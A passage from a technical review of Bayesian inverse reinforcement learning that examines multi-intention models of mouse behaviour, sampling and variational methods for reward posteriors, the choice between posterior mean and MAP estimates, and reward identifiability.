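The PRISM paper includes a simulation that a Markov chain cannot describe exactly. An agent on a 5-by-5 grid tries to reach a corner, and each encounter with a barrier adds one to a hidden frustration counter $c$. The agent then changes its goal with probability $0.15c$, up to a maximum of 0.9, and the counter resets when the goal changes. The probability of a switch is therefore 15 percent at the first encounter and 45 percent at the third, if the agent hasn't switched by then.

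With 1,024 trajectories and two intentions, PRISM predicted withheld behaviour best, with HIQL close behind. The PRISM paper shows one trajectory in which the inferred intention changes sharply after repeated barriers. PRISM's rewards were only modestly better than HIQL's. Its average error in the values of states was 5.60 against 6.12 for the intention of giving up, and 2.40 against 2.51 for the intention of reaching the corner. The paper says that PRISM had the lowest error under both intentions, but in its table a method with only one intention has a lower error for reaching the corner, 2.06. That method had a larger error for giving up, 6.74, presumably because its single reward mostly describes the first goal. The simulation therefore supports the claim that memory helps to predict switches more strongly than the claim that it improves the rewards.

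### What the labyrinth data show

Early analyses of the labyrinth used short, preselected stretches of behaviour. Ashwood and colleagues fitted 200 trajectories from the thirsty mice and settled on two goal maps, one for water and one for home. Home became more rewarding than water after about six seconds. HIQL also found two intentions, labelled "thirsty" and "tired", and chose the number with the Bayesian information criterion, which scores a model by its fit minus a penalty for each extra parameter.

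Ke and colleagues instead cut the recordings into 238 trajectories of 500 steps, long enough to contain several changes of goal. They report three intentions: seeking water, going home and exploring. PRISM found three similar intentions in the same trajectories. Its average test log-likelihood was −0.65 per step, compared with −0.73 for SWIRL with $L = 2$. If these are natural logarithms, PRISM gave the typical action a probability about 8 percent higher than SWIRL did.

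PRISM's lead over SWIRL is hard to interpret for two reasons. Ke and colleagues found that SWIRL predicted better with $L = 3$ and $L = 4$ than with $L = 2$, so PRISM was not compared with the strongest version of SWIRL. The bigger concern is that PRISM's network sees the current action when it infers the intention. Suppose a mouse turns left or right at random, and one intention gives left a probability of 0.9 while another gives right 0.9. A network that has already seen the turn can select the matching intention every time and score $\ln 0.9 \approx -0.11$, although no real forecast could average better than $\ln 0.5 \approx -0.69$. The PRISM paper gives no formula for its test log-likelihood, so it is unclear whether its score includes this advantage. Ke and colleagues compute SWIRL's from the forward pass, in which the probabilities of the intentions depend only on earlier steps.

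The number of intentions was also the researchers' choice. PRISM's test score keeps improving as they add more:

| Intentions | Test log-likelihood per step |
|---|---|
| 1 | −0.87 |
| 2 | −0.76 |
| 3 | −0.65 |
| 4 | −0.59 |
| 5 | −0.55 |
| 6 | −0.52 |

The researchers describe a plateau from four intentions onwards. They chose three because the task has two obvious events, drinking and going home, and exploration covers the rest. Three also allowed a comparison with SWIRL. Ke and colleagues found that a fourth intention mainly split exploration into two similar parts, so they kept three for simplicity. These reasons are sensible, but they rest on what the researchers already believed about mice, which is in effect an informal prior on $K$.

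### Whether the intentions are real

Better prediction is decent evidence that one fixed reward, depending only on the current state, is the wrong model, but much weaker evidence that the animal switches between three goals.

In preliminary experiments, a version of PRISM with a proper transition prior predicted behaviour about as well but produced reward maps that were harder to interpret. Two models can therefore predict almost equally well and still imply different things about what the mouse wants. Preferring the more readable maps is reasonable when the aim is a useful description, but they may not be the more accurate account of the mouse's motives.

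A single goal can also look like several if the model leaves out something the agent remembers. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* infers one reward that depends on what has already happened, such as "get water, then go home". PRISM's other real data set, of robot arms operated by people, illustrates the problem. With four intentions, PRISM divided the recordings into approaching an object, grasping it, carrying it and idling. These could be four goals, but a person moving a cup across a table would probably say they had one goal throughout. The test score again kept rising up to six intentions, but the researchers stopped at four because the extra segments were too brief to name.

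The data have not ruled out gradual change either. The HIQL paper argues that HIQL's lead over dynamic IRL suggests that goals change in steps. But HIQL already predicted better when both methods had a single intention, so part of the lead comes from how it fits rewards. The paper also reports a simulation with abrupt switches, in which trying values of $\sigma$ up to 10 made little difference. At $\sigma = 10$ the random walk hardly penalises a jump of 1, so the smoothness prior is unlikely to have been the main obstacle. The shared path of weights is a more plausible obstacle, because the simulated agents switched at different times. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) still uses continuous weights, both for mice in a maze and for mice moving freely.

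Evidence from outside the recorded paths would be more convincing. Ke and colleagues used recordings of mice wandering in an empty arena, for which Markowitz and colleagues had also measured dopamine in a 2023 study. They fitted five intentions and compared each inferred reward map with the average dopamine fluctuations while that intention was active. The correlations ranged from 0.04 to 0.48, so two or three of the intentions may correspond to something in the brain, and at least one shows almost no sign of it. The labyrinth experiment also included ten mice that had free access to water beforehand. Neither dynamic IRL nor HIQL found a water-seeking intention in them, but their labyrinth had no water port, so this is not a good test of whether the intention reflects thirst. A better experiment would keep the port and vary only how thirsty the mice are. If the intentions are real, the mice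 should switch to seeking water more often when thirsty, while the reward map for that intention stays roughly the same.

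## Computing the posterior and reporting one reward from it

Once the analyst has chosen a likelihood and a prior, Bayes' theorem determines the posterior. For the commuter, a spreadsheet is enough to compute it. With the path-level maximum-entropy likelihood, 8 bridge trips out of 10 and a standard Gaussian prior, the posterior density of $\theta$ is proportional to

$$\frac{e^{8\theta}}{(e^\theta + 2)^{10}}\; e^{-\theta^2/2}.$$

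The area under this curve is the denominator in Bayes' theorem. It has no simple formula, but the curve's heights at a hundred evenly spaced values of $\theta$ are enough to approximate it accurately. The same heights give a posterior mean of 1.40 and a standard deviation of 0.57. The MAP estimate of 1.37 is close to the mean because the curve is nearly symmetric.

This approach fails with more parameters. A hundred values for each of five weights make ten billion combinations, and each one requires solving a planning problem. This is because the likelihood depends on what the expert would do under a given reward, so computing it requires first finding $Q^*$ or the partition function. In problems that need deep neural networks, solving one planning problem can take hours, and *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chan and van der Schaar, 2021) points out that a sampling method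 would have to do so thousands of times. Methods for several intentions have the same difficulty within each group.

### Sampling with PolicyWalk

Ramachandran and Amir (2007) estimate the posterior by sampling from it with PolicyWalk, a Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) algorithm. PolicyWalk moves from one possible reward to another and, in the long run, visits each in proportion to its posterior probability. The average of the visited rewards estimates the posterior mean.

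PolicyWalk lays a grid over the space of reward vectors and starts at a random point. At each step it picks a neighbouring point at random and moves there if the posterior density is higher. If the density is lower, it moves with probability equal to the neighbour's density divided by the current point's, and otherwise stays. The unknown denominator of the posterior cancels in this ratio. For the commuter, the density at $\theta = 1$ is 0.82 times the density at 1.5, so a sampler at 1 always accepts a move to 1.5 and accepts the reverse move 82 percent of the time.

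To save planning, PolicyWalk stores the optimal policy for its current reward. The Q-values of a fixed policy are linear in the rewards, so recomputing them for the neighbouring reward takes little computation. If no action has a higher Q-value than the one the policy takes, the old policy is still optimal and no planning is necessary. Otherwise, the algorithm improves the old policy until it is optimal again, which usually takes only a few rounds because the reward has barely changed.

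On random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states, PolicyWalk's posterior mean reward was closer to the true reward than the one from Ng and Russell's algorithm, and it led to better policies. The simulated experts were imperfect, which suits a probabilistic likelihood.

A sampler "mixes" well if its starting point soon stops affecting its samples. Ramachandran and Amir prove that, with a uniform prior, the number of steps PolicyWalk needs to mix grows only with the square of the number of states. But the proof requires the largest allowed reward to be inversely proportional to the number of states. They consider this harmless because one can scale the rewards up afterwards without changing the optimal policy. But in the Boltzmann model, the scale of the rewards affects how consistently the expert chooses better actions. With 1,000 states, a largest reward of 1/1,000, a discount factor of 0.9 and $\beta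 = 1$, no expert would choose the better of two actions more than 51 percent of the time. Raising $\beta$ to compensate makes the bound on the number of steps grow exponentially with the number of states, so the theorem gives little assurance that PolicyWalk mixes well for realistic experts.

PolicyWalk can indeed be slow. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared it with their own sampler, ValueWalk, which reverses the calculation. ValueWalk proposes Q-values and derives the rewards from them:

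$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a) \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

This takes a few additions and multiplications, whereas the opposite direction requires solving a planning problem. Changing variables changes the density, so the algorithm multiplies the prior by a correction factor. It also uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which follows the gradient of the posterior to find distant points that are still probable. For a fair comparison, Bajgar and colleagues added Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to PolicyWalk too.

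| Sampler | Grid of 9 states | Grid of 36 states | Grid of 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk with gradients | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

The numbers are seconds per effective sample, the time needed to collect as much information as one independent draw gives. A thousand effective samples for the largest grid would take PolicyWalk about 68 hours and ValueWalk 13 minutes. PolicyWalk's successive rewards differ so little that Bajgar and colleagues drew a million of them for the smallest grid, compared with 1,000 from ValueWalk, and the two posteriors matched at those sample sizes.

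The usual check for poor mixing is to run several chains from different starting rewards and compare the spread between chains with the spread within them. The statistic $\hat R$ summarises this comparison, and values well above 1 mean that the chains disagree. ValueWalk's $\hat R$ was at most 1.01 on the smallest grid. A value near 1 does not prove that the chains explored the whole posterior, because they may all have missed the same peak.

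Sampling still takes a lot of computation in larger problems. For three simulated control tasks with continuous states, ValueWalk took between 2 and 19 hours on a graphics processor. Samplers now commonly use gradients, and *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* uses one that combines gradient steps with random noise.

### Climbing to the MAP estimate

If the analyst only wants the peak of the posterior, gradient ascent can find it without exploring the rest. Choi and Kim showed how to do this in 2011 for likelihoods that depend on $Q^*$. All rewards that share an optimal policy form a region within which $Q^*$ is linear in the reward, so its gradient is easy to compute. The gradient may not exist on the boundaries between regions, but a search almost never lands exactly on one.

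Choi and Kim's algorithm stores each optimal policy it finds, along with the inequalities that define the region of rewards for which that policy is optimal. After each gradient step, it checks whether the new reward falls in a stored region and solves a planning problem only if it doesn't. This made the search 1.5 to 4.2 times faster. In a 24-by-24 gridworld, gradient ascent used far less computing time than PolicyWalk, and the gap widened when the number of weights rose from 36 to 144.

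A search for the reward with the highest posterior density can stop at a local peak, because the Boltzmann log-likelihood is not generally concave. If searches from different starting rewards end at different places, the analyst can keep the result with the highest density, but there may be a higher peak that no search reached.

A MAP estimate alone also doesn't show how uncertain it is. The curvature of the log posterior at the peak gives a rough measure. For the commuter, it implies a standard deviation of 0.56, almost the same as the true 0.57. When the posterior has several peaks, the curvature at one describes only that peak and can greatly understate the uncertainty.

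### Fitting a simpler distribution

Variational inference approximates the whole posterior by optimisation instead of sampling. The analyst chooses a family of simple distributions, usually Gaussians, and looks for the member $q$ closest to the posterior in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. That divergence contains the unknown $p(D)$, but rearranging Bayes' theorem gives

$$\log p(D) = \Big\{\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(D \mid r)] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(r)\,\|\,p(r)\big)\Big\} + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(r)\,\|\,p(r \mid D)\big).$$

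The left side does not depend on $q$, so raising the expression in braces, the evidence lower bound, lowers the last term by the same amount. The bound contains only the likelihood and the prior. It is high when the rewards drawn from $q$ explain the demonstrations and $q$ stays close to the prior. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* makes a similar trade-off with a different measure of fit.

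The bound still contains $Q^*$ for every reward that $q$ allows. Chan and van der Schaar avoid the repeated planning with AVRIL, which trains two neural networks together. One outputs a mean and variance for the reward in each state, and the other learns a single Q-function. A penalty encourages the reward implied by the Q-function to be probable under the first network's distribution. Chan and van der Schaar estimate that AVRIL is faster than MCMC by a factor roughly equal to the number of samples MCMC would need. On the control tasks that took ValueWalk hours, AVRIL finished in 1 to 5 minutes.

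AVRIL understates uncertainty. Many Q-functions may fit the demonstrations, but AVRIL keeps only one, and its rewards cluster around those implied by that Q-function. In a 3-by-3 gridworld, Bajgar and colleagues found that the standard deviation of its reward posterior was below 0.2 in five of the nine states, where sampling gave standard deviations between 40 and 64. Raising the strength of the consistency penalty from 0.2 to 0.5 removed almost all the uncertainty, while lowering it to 0.1 gave a posterior close to the prior.

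Q-based variational IRL (QVIRL), published in August 2026, models uncertainty about the Q-values directly. For each state and action, a neural network outputs the mean and standard deviation of the optimal Q-value, together with a few numbers that determine its correlation with other Q-values. The correlations matter because adding a constant to every Q-value in a state leaves the expert's choice probabilities unchanged. The demonstrations therefore constrain the differences between Q-values more than their level.

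QVIRL derives the rewards from the Q-values with the same equation as ValueWalk. The equation includes the maximum of several Gaussian variables, which is not itself Gaussian. QVIRL handles the actions one at a time and replaces each running maximum with a Gaussian of approximately the same mean and variance, a technique Charles Clark published in 1961. It also uses an approximate formula for the average probability of each action.

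QVIRL penalises uncertainty less than the standard bound does, because it takes the logarithm of an action's average probability rather than the average of the logarithms. If the demonstrated action has a probability of 0.9 under half of the plausible Q-values and 0.1 under the other half, QVIRL's score is $\ln 0.5 \approx -0.69$ and the standard one is $-1.20$.

Bajgar and colleagues tested QVIRL on 100 random 8-by-8 gridworlds, each with five demonstrations of five steps. They used 5,000 ValueWalk samples as the reference posterior and tuned AVRIL's penalty on ten separate gridworlds.

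| Measure | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the reference posterior | 0 | 0.49 | 1.70 |
| True rewards inside the 90% interval | 89% | 90% | 52% |
| Return of the policy for the mean reward | 75.4 | 70.8 | −22.2 |

A return of 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches the best possible one. AVRIL's 90 percent intervals contained the true reward only about half the time, so they were too narrow. QVIRL's 90 percent coverage is limited evidence for the method, because the researchers drew the true rewards from the same prior that they gave the methods. An algorithm that ignored the demonstrations and returned the prior would also have achieved 90 percent coverage. QVIRL's small distance from the reference posterior and the good returns of its policies are better evidence.

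Each training run took 2 to 15 minutes on one processor core, except for two Atari games that QVIRL learned to play from the pixels on the screen. Those runs used a graphics processor and took 90 minutes for Pong and about 7 hours for Space Invaders. QVIRL scored 19.7 on Pong and 701 on Space Invaders, close to the 20.0 and 740 of IQ-Learn, a strong imitation method that learns a single Q-function. Good scores on these games don't show that the uncertainty is right, and no sampler can provide a reference posterior for problems of this size. A practical check is to run the variational method and a sampler on a smaller version of the problem and compare the widths of their posteriors.

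### The case for the posterior mean

*Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that the same MCMC samples can provide either a mean or a MAP estimate of the reward. The choice between them therefore depends on how the reward will be used.

Ramachandran and Amir give a strong argument for the mean when an agent has to act on the inferred reward. Define the policy loss as the value that the agent gives up by following a policy $\pi$ instead of the optimal policy for the true reward. The agent doesn't know the true reward, so it averages the loss over the posterior:

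$$\mathbb{E}[\text{loss}] = \mathbb{E}[V^*(r)] - \mathbb{E}[V^\pi(r)].$$

The first term is the same for every policy. In the second term, a fixed policy's value is linear in the rewards, so its average over the posterior equals its value under the posterior mean reward. The policy with the lowest expected loss is therefore the optimal policy for that mean reward.

Suppose an automated car has to choose a route for the commuter, and the posterior gives a probability of 0.6 to $\theta = 1$ and 0.4 to $\theta = -3$. The mean is $-0.6$, so a car that uses the mean avoids the bridge. This is probably the wrong route, but if it is wrong, the loss is only 1, so the expected loss is 0.6. A car that uses the most probable reward takes the bridge, with an expected loss of $0.4 \times 3 = 1.2$.

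Ramachandran and Amir state the theorem for any norm of the losses across states. Their proof shows that the policy maximises the expected value in each state. This establishes the theorem for the sum of the losses, but not for norms that give extra weight to large losses, such as the square root of the sum of squares.

### The case for the MAP estimate

Choi and Kim object that the posterior mean averages over many rewards that don't fit the behaviour. Their example is a row of five states, $s_1$ to $s_5$, with true rewards of 0.1, 0, 0, 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9. One action moves the agent right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4. The other always returns it to $s_1$. The first action is optimal in every state.

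The observer sees optimal actions in all five states, knows that the middle rewards are 0, and has to estimate the other two, which lie between 0 and 1. The priors are Gaussians with a variance of 1, centred on the true values of 0.1 and 1. Even with these priors, the optimal policy for the posterior mean wrongly chooses the returning action in $s_1$, so an agent that starts there never leaves. With a uniform prior, it does so in both $s_1$ and $s_2$. The MAP reward gives the correct policy under both priors.

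If a move past either end of the chain leaves the agent in place, moving right from $s_1$ is optimal only when the reward at $s_5$ is at least 3.9 times the reward at $s_1$. Only about 13 percent of the possible pairs of rewards meet this condition. The Boltzmann likelihood allows for mistakes in the observed actions, so it doesn't exclude the other pairs, and the mean does badly because they pull it towards them.

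The priors also give the MAP estimate an advantage over the mean. Restricting them to the range from 0 to 1 leaves their peaks at the true values but moves their means to 0.47 and 0.54. Before any behaviour is observed, the MAP estimate is therefore exactly right, while the prior mean already favours staying in $s_1$.

The example is consistent with the theorem, because the theorem averages the loss over all the rewards in the posterior, while Choi and Kim measure it under one true reward. Under the true rewards, staying in $s_1$ forever has a value of 1.0 and moving right has a value of 2.1, so staying loses 1.1. But if both end rewards were 0.5, staying would be worth 5.0 and moving right only 2.3, so leaving would lose 2.7. If these were the only two possibilities, an agent would minimise its expected loss by staying whenever the second had a probability above about 0.3.

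The gridworlds of Bajgar and colleagues show the same difference on a larger scale. The optimal policy for the true reward scores 100 under that reward, but 64 on average over ValueWalk's posterior. The policy for the posterior mean reward scores 75 under the true reward and 112 on average over the posterior.

Choi and Kim also computed the posterior mean for the fast driver in the simulated car race described earlier.

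| | Goal weight | Speed weight | Steps to the goal | Steps at high speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 1.00 | 0.10 | 20.4 | 12.4 |
| MAP estimate | 1.00 | 0.29 | 24.8 | 16.0 |
| Posterior mean | 0.96 | 0.32 | 33.0 | 22.2 |

Like the MAP estimate, the mean exaggerates the preference for speed, and if the reward for speed is large enough, the car will keep driving fast instead of finishing. The two estimates have only slightly different weights, but the mean's policy takes 8 more steps. For a second driver, who preferred low speeds, both estimates led to the expert's policy.

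This is fair evidence that the MAP estimate can work better in practice, but the prior again peaked at the true goal weight. The MAP and mean estimates also came from different algorithms. PolicyWalk estimates the mean from a finite number of correlated samples, so some of its error may come from poor mixing.

### Choosing what to report

The mean is the better choice for an agent that will act many times under uncertain rewards, when losses add up and the analyst trusts the prior and the likelihood. This also holds in a new environment if the same rewards apply there. But the mean can describe a person poorly. If the posterior has equal peaks at $\theta = 2$ and $\theta = -2$, the mean of 0 describes a commuter who is indifferent to the bridge, even though the evidence suggests the commuter is not.

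A MAP estimate suits a posterior with one clear peak, or a user who needs a reward that is plausible as a whole and quick to compute. The estimate is always a reward that is relatively probable under the model. However, a tall, narrow peak may contain little of the total probability, and rescaling the reward nonlinearly moves the peak. Ramachandran and Amir consider the MAP estimate less representative than the mean for IRL because the posterior typically has several peaks. If the aim is only to estimate the weights accurately, the mean minimises expected squared error and the median minimises expected absolute error.

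These summaries can differ even when the posterior has a single peak. After 10 bridge trips out of 10 with a Laplace prior of scale 1, the commuter's posterior has a long right tail, so its peak is at 2.89, its median at 3.22 and its mean at 3.41. To forecast the next trip, the analyst should average the predicted probability over the posterior, which gives a 90 percent chance of the bridge. Putting the mean weight into the model instead gives 94 percent, which is overconfident.

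The whole distribution is necessary when some mistakes would be much worse than others. Suppose the automated car's posterior now gives a probability of 0.9 to $\theta = 1$ and 0.1 to $\theta = -3$. The mean is 0.6, so the bridge is the better choice under both the mean and the MAP estimate. A cautious designer might still reject it because of the possible loss of 3. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) maximises a weighted combination of a policy's average return over the posterior and its conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return in the worst cases, such as the worst tenth. The designer sets the weights. For the worst tenth, the bridge has a CVaR of $-3$ and the ring road has 0.

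Brown and colleagues use linear programming to compute the best policy from posterior samples, which is efficient when the number of states is moderate. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the approach to continuous states and actions. Planning only for the worst possible reward can make an agent too cautious to be useful, although it would be simpler. Brown and colleagues give the example of a robot that avoids every unfamiliar patch of red floor in case it is lava.

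Risk-averse planning depends on the tails of the posterior, where approximations are often least accurate. In the gridworld tests of Bajgar and colleagues, switching from the mean to CVaR with ValueWalk's samples raised the return in the worst tenth of cases from 59.9 to 62.1 and lowered the average return from 112.1 to 107.7. With QVIRL's approximation, the same switch raised the return in the worst tenth only from 49.0 to 49.7 and lowered the average from 106.4 to 89.6. An analyst who wants a cautious plan should use a sampler if the problem is small enough, and otherwise check that the approximate posterior has realistic tails.

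The whole posterior also helps an analyst decide what to observe next, since the most useful demonstrations are those that would most reduce uncertainty. When Bajgar and colleagues used each method to choose the starting states for new demonstrations, QVIRL learned almost as quickly as ValueWalk. AVRIL stopped improving after about ten requests, presumably because its posterior no longer reflected how uncertain the reward still was.

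## Testing how much of the answer comes from the prior

Some of the uncertainty in a posterior shrinks as demonstrations accumulate, and some of it never does. The commuter example shows both kinds once we drop the convention that the ring-road routes have a reward of 0. Let the bridge have a reward of $a$ and each ring-road route a reward of $b$, with independent standard Gaussian priors on the two. In the path-level maximum-entropy model, the probability of the bridge is

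$$\frac{e^a}{e^a + 2e^b} = \frac{e^{a-b}}{e^{a-b}+2},$$

so the trips carry information about $a-b$ and none about $a+b$. The table assumes that the commuter takes the bridge on 80 percent of trips throughout.

| Trips | Estimate of $a-b$ | Standard deviation of $a-b$ | Standard deviation of $a+b$ | Influence of the prior on $a-b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.63 | 0.63 | 1.41 | 0.20 |
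| 100 | 2.02 | 0.24 | 1.41 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 2.07 | 0.08 | 1.41 | 0.003 |

The last column shows how far the MAP estimate of $a-b$ moves for each unit by which the analyst moves its prior mean. For $a+b$ this number is always 1. With many parameters, let $\Sigma$ be the covariance of a Gaussian prior and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the negative log-likelihood at the MAP estimate. Moving the prior mean by a small vector $\delta$ then moves the estimate by

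$$(H + \Sigma^{-1})^{-1}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,\delta.$$

If the likelihood is flat in the direction of $\delta$, then $H\delta = 0$ and the estimate moves by exactly $\delta$, because the prior alone determines the estimate in that direction.

### What unlimited trips leave open

Observing unlimited trips would fix $a-b$ at 2.08, but the individual values of $a$ and $b$ would still depend on the prior. Zero-centred Gaussian priors with equal variances give $a = 1.04$ and $b = -1.04$. If the variance is 4 for $a$ and 1 for $b$, the bridge accounts for four fifths of the difference, so $a = 1.66$ and $b = -0.42$.

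Both pairs predict the same behaviour on the old roads. But suppose the commuter's employer now allows working from home, and roadworks have closed the bridge and the south route for the day. The commuter chooses between the north route, with reward $b$, and staying home, with a known reward of 0, and travels with probability $e^b/(e^b+1)$.

| How the analyst splits the difference | $a$ | $b$ | Probability of travelling |
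|---|---|---|---|
| Sets the ring-road reward to 0 | 2.08 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Gaussian priors, variances 4 and 1 | 1.66 | −0.42 | 0.40 |
| Gaussian priors, equal variances | 1.04 | −1.04 | 0.26 |

The first row uses the old convention. It was harmless when every option was a route to work, but here it acts as a prior that puts all its probability on one value of $b$.

The uncertainty is large even within a single row. When both prior variances are 1, the central 95 percent of the posterior for $b$ runs from −2.43 to 0.35, which corresponds to a probability of travelling between 0.08 and 0.59. More trips on the old roads would not narrow that range.

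A shift in a parameter's estimate away from the prior mean does not show that the data have informed that parameter. Here the estimate of $b$ has moved from 0 to −1.04, although the trips are equally compatible with any value of $b$. It moved because the trips imply a gap between $a$ and $b$, and the prior spread that gap over both.

### Which rewards produce the same behaviour

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out exactly how much freedom remains when the analyst knows the expert's policy perfectly. They assume an expert who maximises discounted reward plus $\lambda$ times the entropy of the actions, which is the causal-entropy model with $\lambda = 1/\beta$. Rearranging the soft Bellman equations gives

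$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s').$$

This is the freedom described earlier, in which any choice of the state values $v(s)$ gives a reward that produces the policy $\pi$. Cao and colleagues also prove that every reward that produces $\pi$ has this form.

Counting the unknowns gives the same result. With $n$ states and $k$ actions there are $nk$ rewards. The policy's probabilities sum to one in each state, so they supply only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, and $n$ remain free. On a grid with 100 states and 5 actions, a perfectly known policy fixes 400 of the 500 numbers. The other 100 are the state values. The policy depends on the sum of an action's immediate reward and the value of what follows, so an analyst can move reward from one to the other without changing the policy.

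The simplest example is adding the same constant to the reward for every option, including staying home. Raising only $a$ and $b$ by 5 would affect the choice between travelling and staying home.

Potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999, is a larger family of harmless changes. It adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for each move from $s$ to $s'$, where the potential $\Phi$ can be any function of the state. The additions cancel along a path except at its ends, so the optimal policies stay the same. For example, if $\gamma = 1$ and the potential is 1 at the commuter's fork and 0 elsewhere, arriving at the fork adds 1 to the reward and leaving it subtracts 1, so the totals of the three routes do not change.

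The bonus still cancels after the roads change only if it depends on where the driver actually ends up. Suppose a new bypass connects the ring road directly to work, skipping the fork. If the bonus is for arriving at the fork, the driver never receives it, and the original rewards of $\ln 8$ and 0 give the bridge a share of $8/9 \approx 0.89$. If the analyst has instead recorded the bonus under the action "take the ring road", the driver still receives it but no longer loses it later, and the bridge's predicted share drops to 0.75. The two rewards gave the same predictions on the old map, so the old trips could not have shown which was right.

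Cao and colleagues connect this to the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that people's decision rules change when policy changes. A reward that only reproduces behaviour under present conditions is therefore not enough to forecast the effect of a new policy.

### How changed conditions narrow the set

The remedy is to observe the same preferences under different conditions. In the bakery example, the only bakery is on the bridge, so the trips fix only the sum of the bridge and bakery weights, at $\ln 8$. If the bakery moves to the first stretch of the ring road and the bridge's share falls to one half, the bridge weight minus the bakery weight must equal $\ln 2$. Solving the two equations gives 1.39 for the bridge and 0.69 for the bakery, without a prior.

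Cao and colleagues prove a general version. They consider two experts with the same reward and $\lambda$ but different discount factors or transition probabilities. Subtracting one expert's formula from the other's eliminates the unknown reward and leaves $nk$ linear equations in the $2n$ unknown state values. If the two environments differ enough for these equations to have essentially one solution, the two policies together determine the reward up to a constant. Earlier work by Amin and Singh showed that, without the entropy term, observations in several well-chosen environments determine the reward up to scale and a constant, provided it depends only on the state.

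Some changes, such as closing the south route, do not help, because the bridge's share still depends only on $a-b$ and the second set of trips adds no information about the split. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a way to recognise such cases. If shaping the reward with one potential in the first environment and another in the second produces the same new reward, then one cannot tell the original reward from the new one by observing behaviour in these two environments.

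A change that helps in theory can also be nearly useless in practice. Experts with discount factors of 0.90 and 0.91 behave almost identically, so small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the inferred reward. Cao and colleagues recommend checking the singular values of the linear system, which show how much it magnifies such errors.

*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the analysis to three environments and to experts who share an environment and differ only in their discount factors. One degree of freedom, the constant, remains however many experts there are.

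These results assume that the analyst knows the experts' discount factors, which determine how far ahead they plan. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) drops this assumption and tries discount factors at intervals of 0.01. With enough experts, a reward could reproduce all the policies only under the true factors, so the analyst could recover them from the data. But with only two experts in a toy problem, every pair of discount factors had a reward that reproduced both policies exactly, so a perfect fit did not show that the assumed factors were right. About 40 percent of these rewards did badly on new tasks.

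A deadline can provide the variation even with only one environment. Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study deterministic problems that end after a fixed number of steps, with a reward that does not change over time. At the last step only the immediate reward matters, so the expert's choices reveal the differences between immediate rewards in each state. At earlier steps future rewards matter too, so comparing the policy at different distances from the deadline separates immediate rewards from later ones.

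Cao and colleagues generalise this result to random transitions. One of their conditions is that the expert can reach every state in the same number of steps. For a deterministic problem, it is enough that the expert can stay in the starting state and reach every other state from it, and that the deadline is late enough. If the expert has to alternate between two groups of states, adding $c$ to every reward in the first group and subtracting $c/\gamma$ from every reward in the second does not affect any choice.

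The commuter example fails the condition for a simpler reason. Each trip leaves home and never returns, so adding the same constant to the rewards of both options at home doesn't change the behaviour. The constant shifts $a$ and $b$ together, and only the prior could determine that shift. A deadline would not remove this ambiguity, but letting the commuter choose between travelling and staying home would.

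### The gridworld comparison of 2011

An experiment in Choi and Kim's 2011 paper shows how differently a prior can affect the inferred weights and the resulting behaviour. They divided a 24-by-24 grid into 36 square regions and gave each region one reward weight. Moves failed 30 percent of the time, going in a random direction instead. Each method was given 10 trajectories of 50 steps, and the results below are averages over 10 such data sets. The weight error is the Euclidean distance between the true and inferred weights.

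| Method | Prior | Weight error | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy | Uniform | 6.05 | 0.33 |
| Maximum entropy, MAP | True Gaussian | 0.83 | 0.19 |
| Boltzmann, MAP | Uniform | 4.45 | 0.13 |
| Boltzmann, MAP | True Gaussian | 0.83 | 0.16 |
| Boltzmann, posterior mean | Uniform | 3.27 | 1.38 |
| Boltzmann, posterior mean | True Gaussian | 0.86 | 2.21 |
| Maximum margin planning | Gaussian | 0.85 | 10.74 |

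Weight error alone is a poor basis for ranking these methods. With the maximum-entropy likelihood, the Gaussian prior cuts the weight error to about a seventh, but the value lost falls only from 0.33 to 0.19. With the Boltzmann likelihood, the prior greatly improves the weights but makes the policies slightly worse. Maximum margin planning has one of the lowest weight errors but by far the worst policy, which Choi and Kim attribute to the small amount of data.

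Choi and Kim conclude that the correct prior improves both measures, which holds better on their larger problems. With 1,024 weights, the Gaussian prior reduces the value lost from 2.91 to 1.88 for maximum entropy and from 2.17 to 0.87 for the Boltzmann MAP estimate. This makes sense because 500 recorded actions leave much more undetermined with 1,024 weights than with 36.

The prior was correct because Choi and Kim drew the true weights from the same zero-centred Gaussian, an advantage nobody has with a real expert. A useful baseline for how much the demonstrations added is the error from ignoring them and guessing zero for every weight. Choi and Kim give the Gaussian's variance as 0.1, which makes the baseline for 36 weights $\sqrt{36 \times 0.1} \approx 1.9$. The fitted weights' error of 0.83 is a clear improvement on that. But if 0.1 was really the standard deviation, the baseline is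 0.6, and the fitted weights are less accurate than guessing zero.

The other problem sizes help to decide between these readings:

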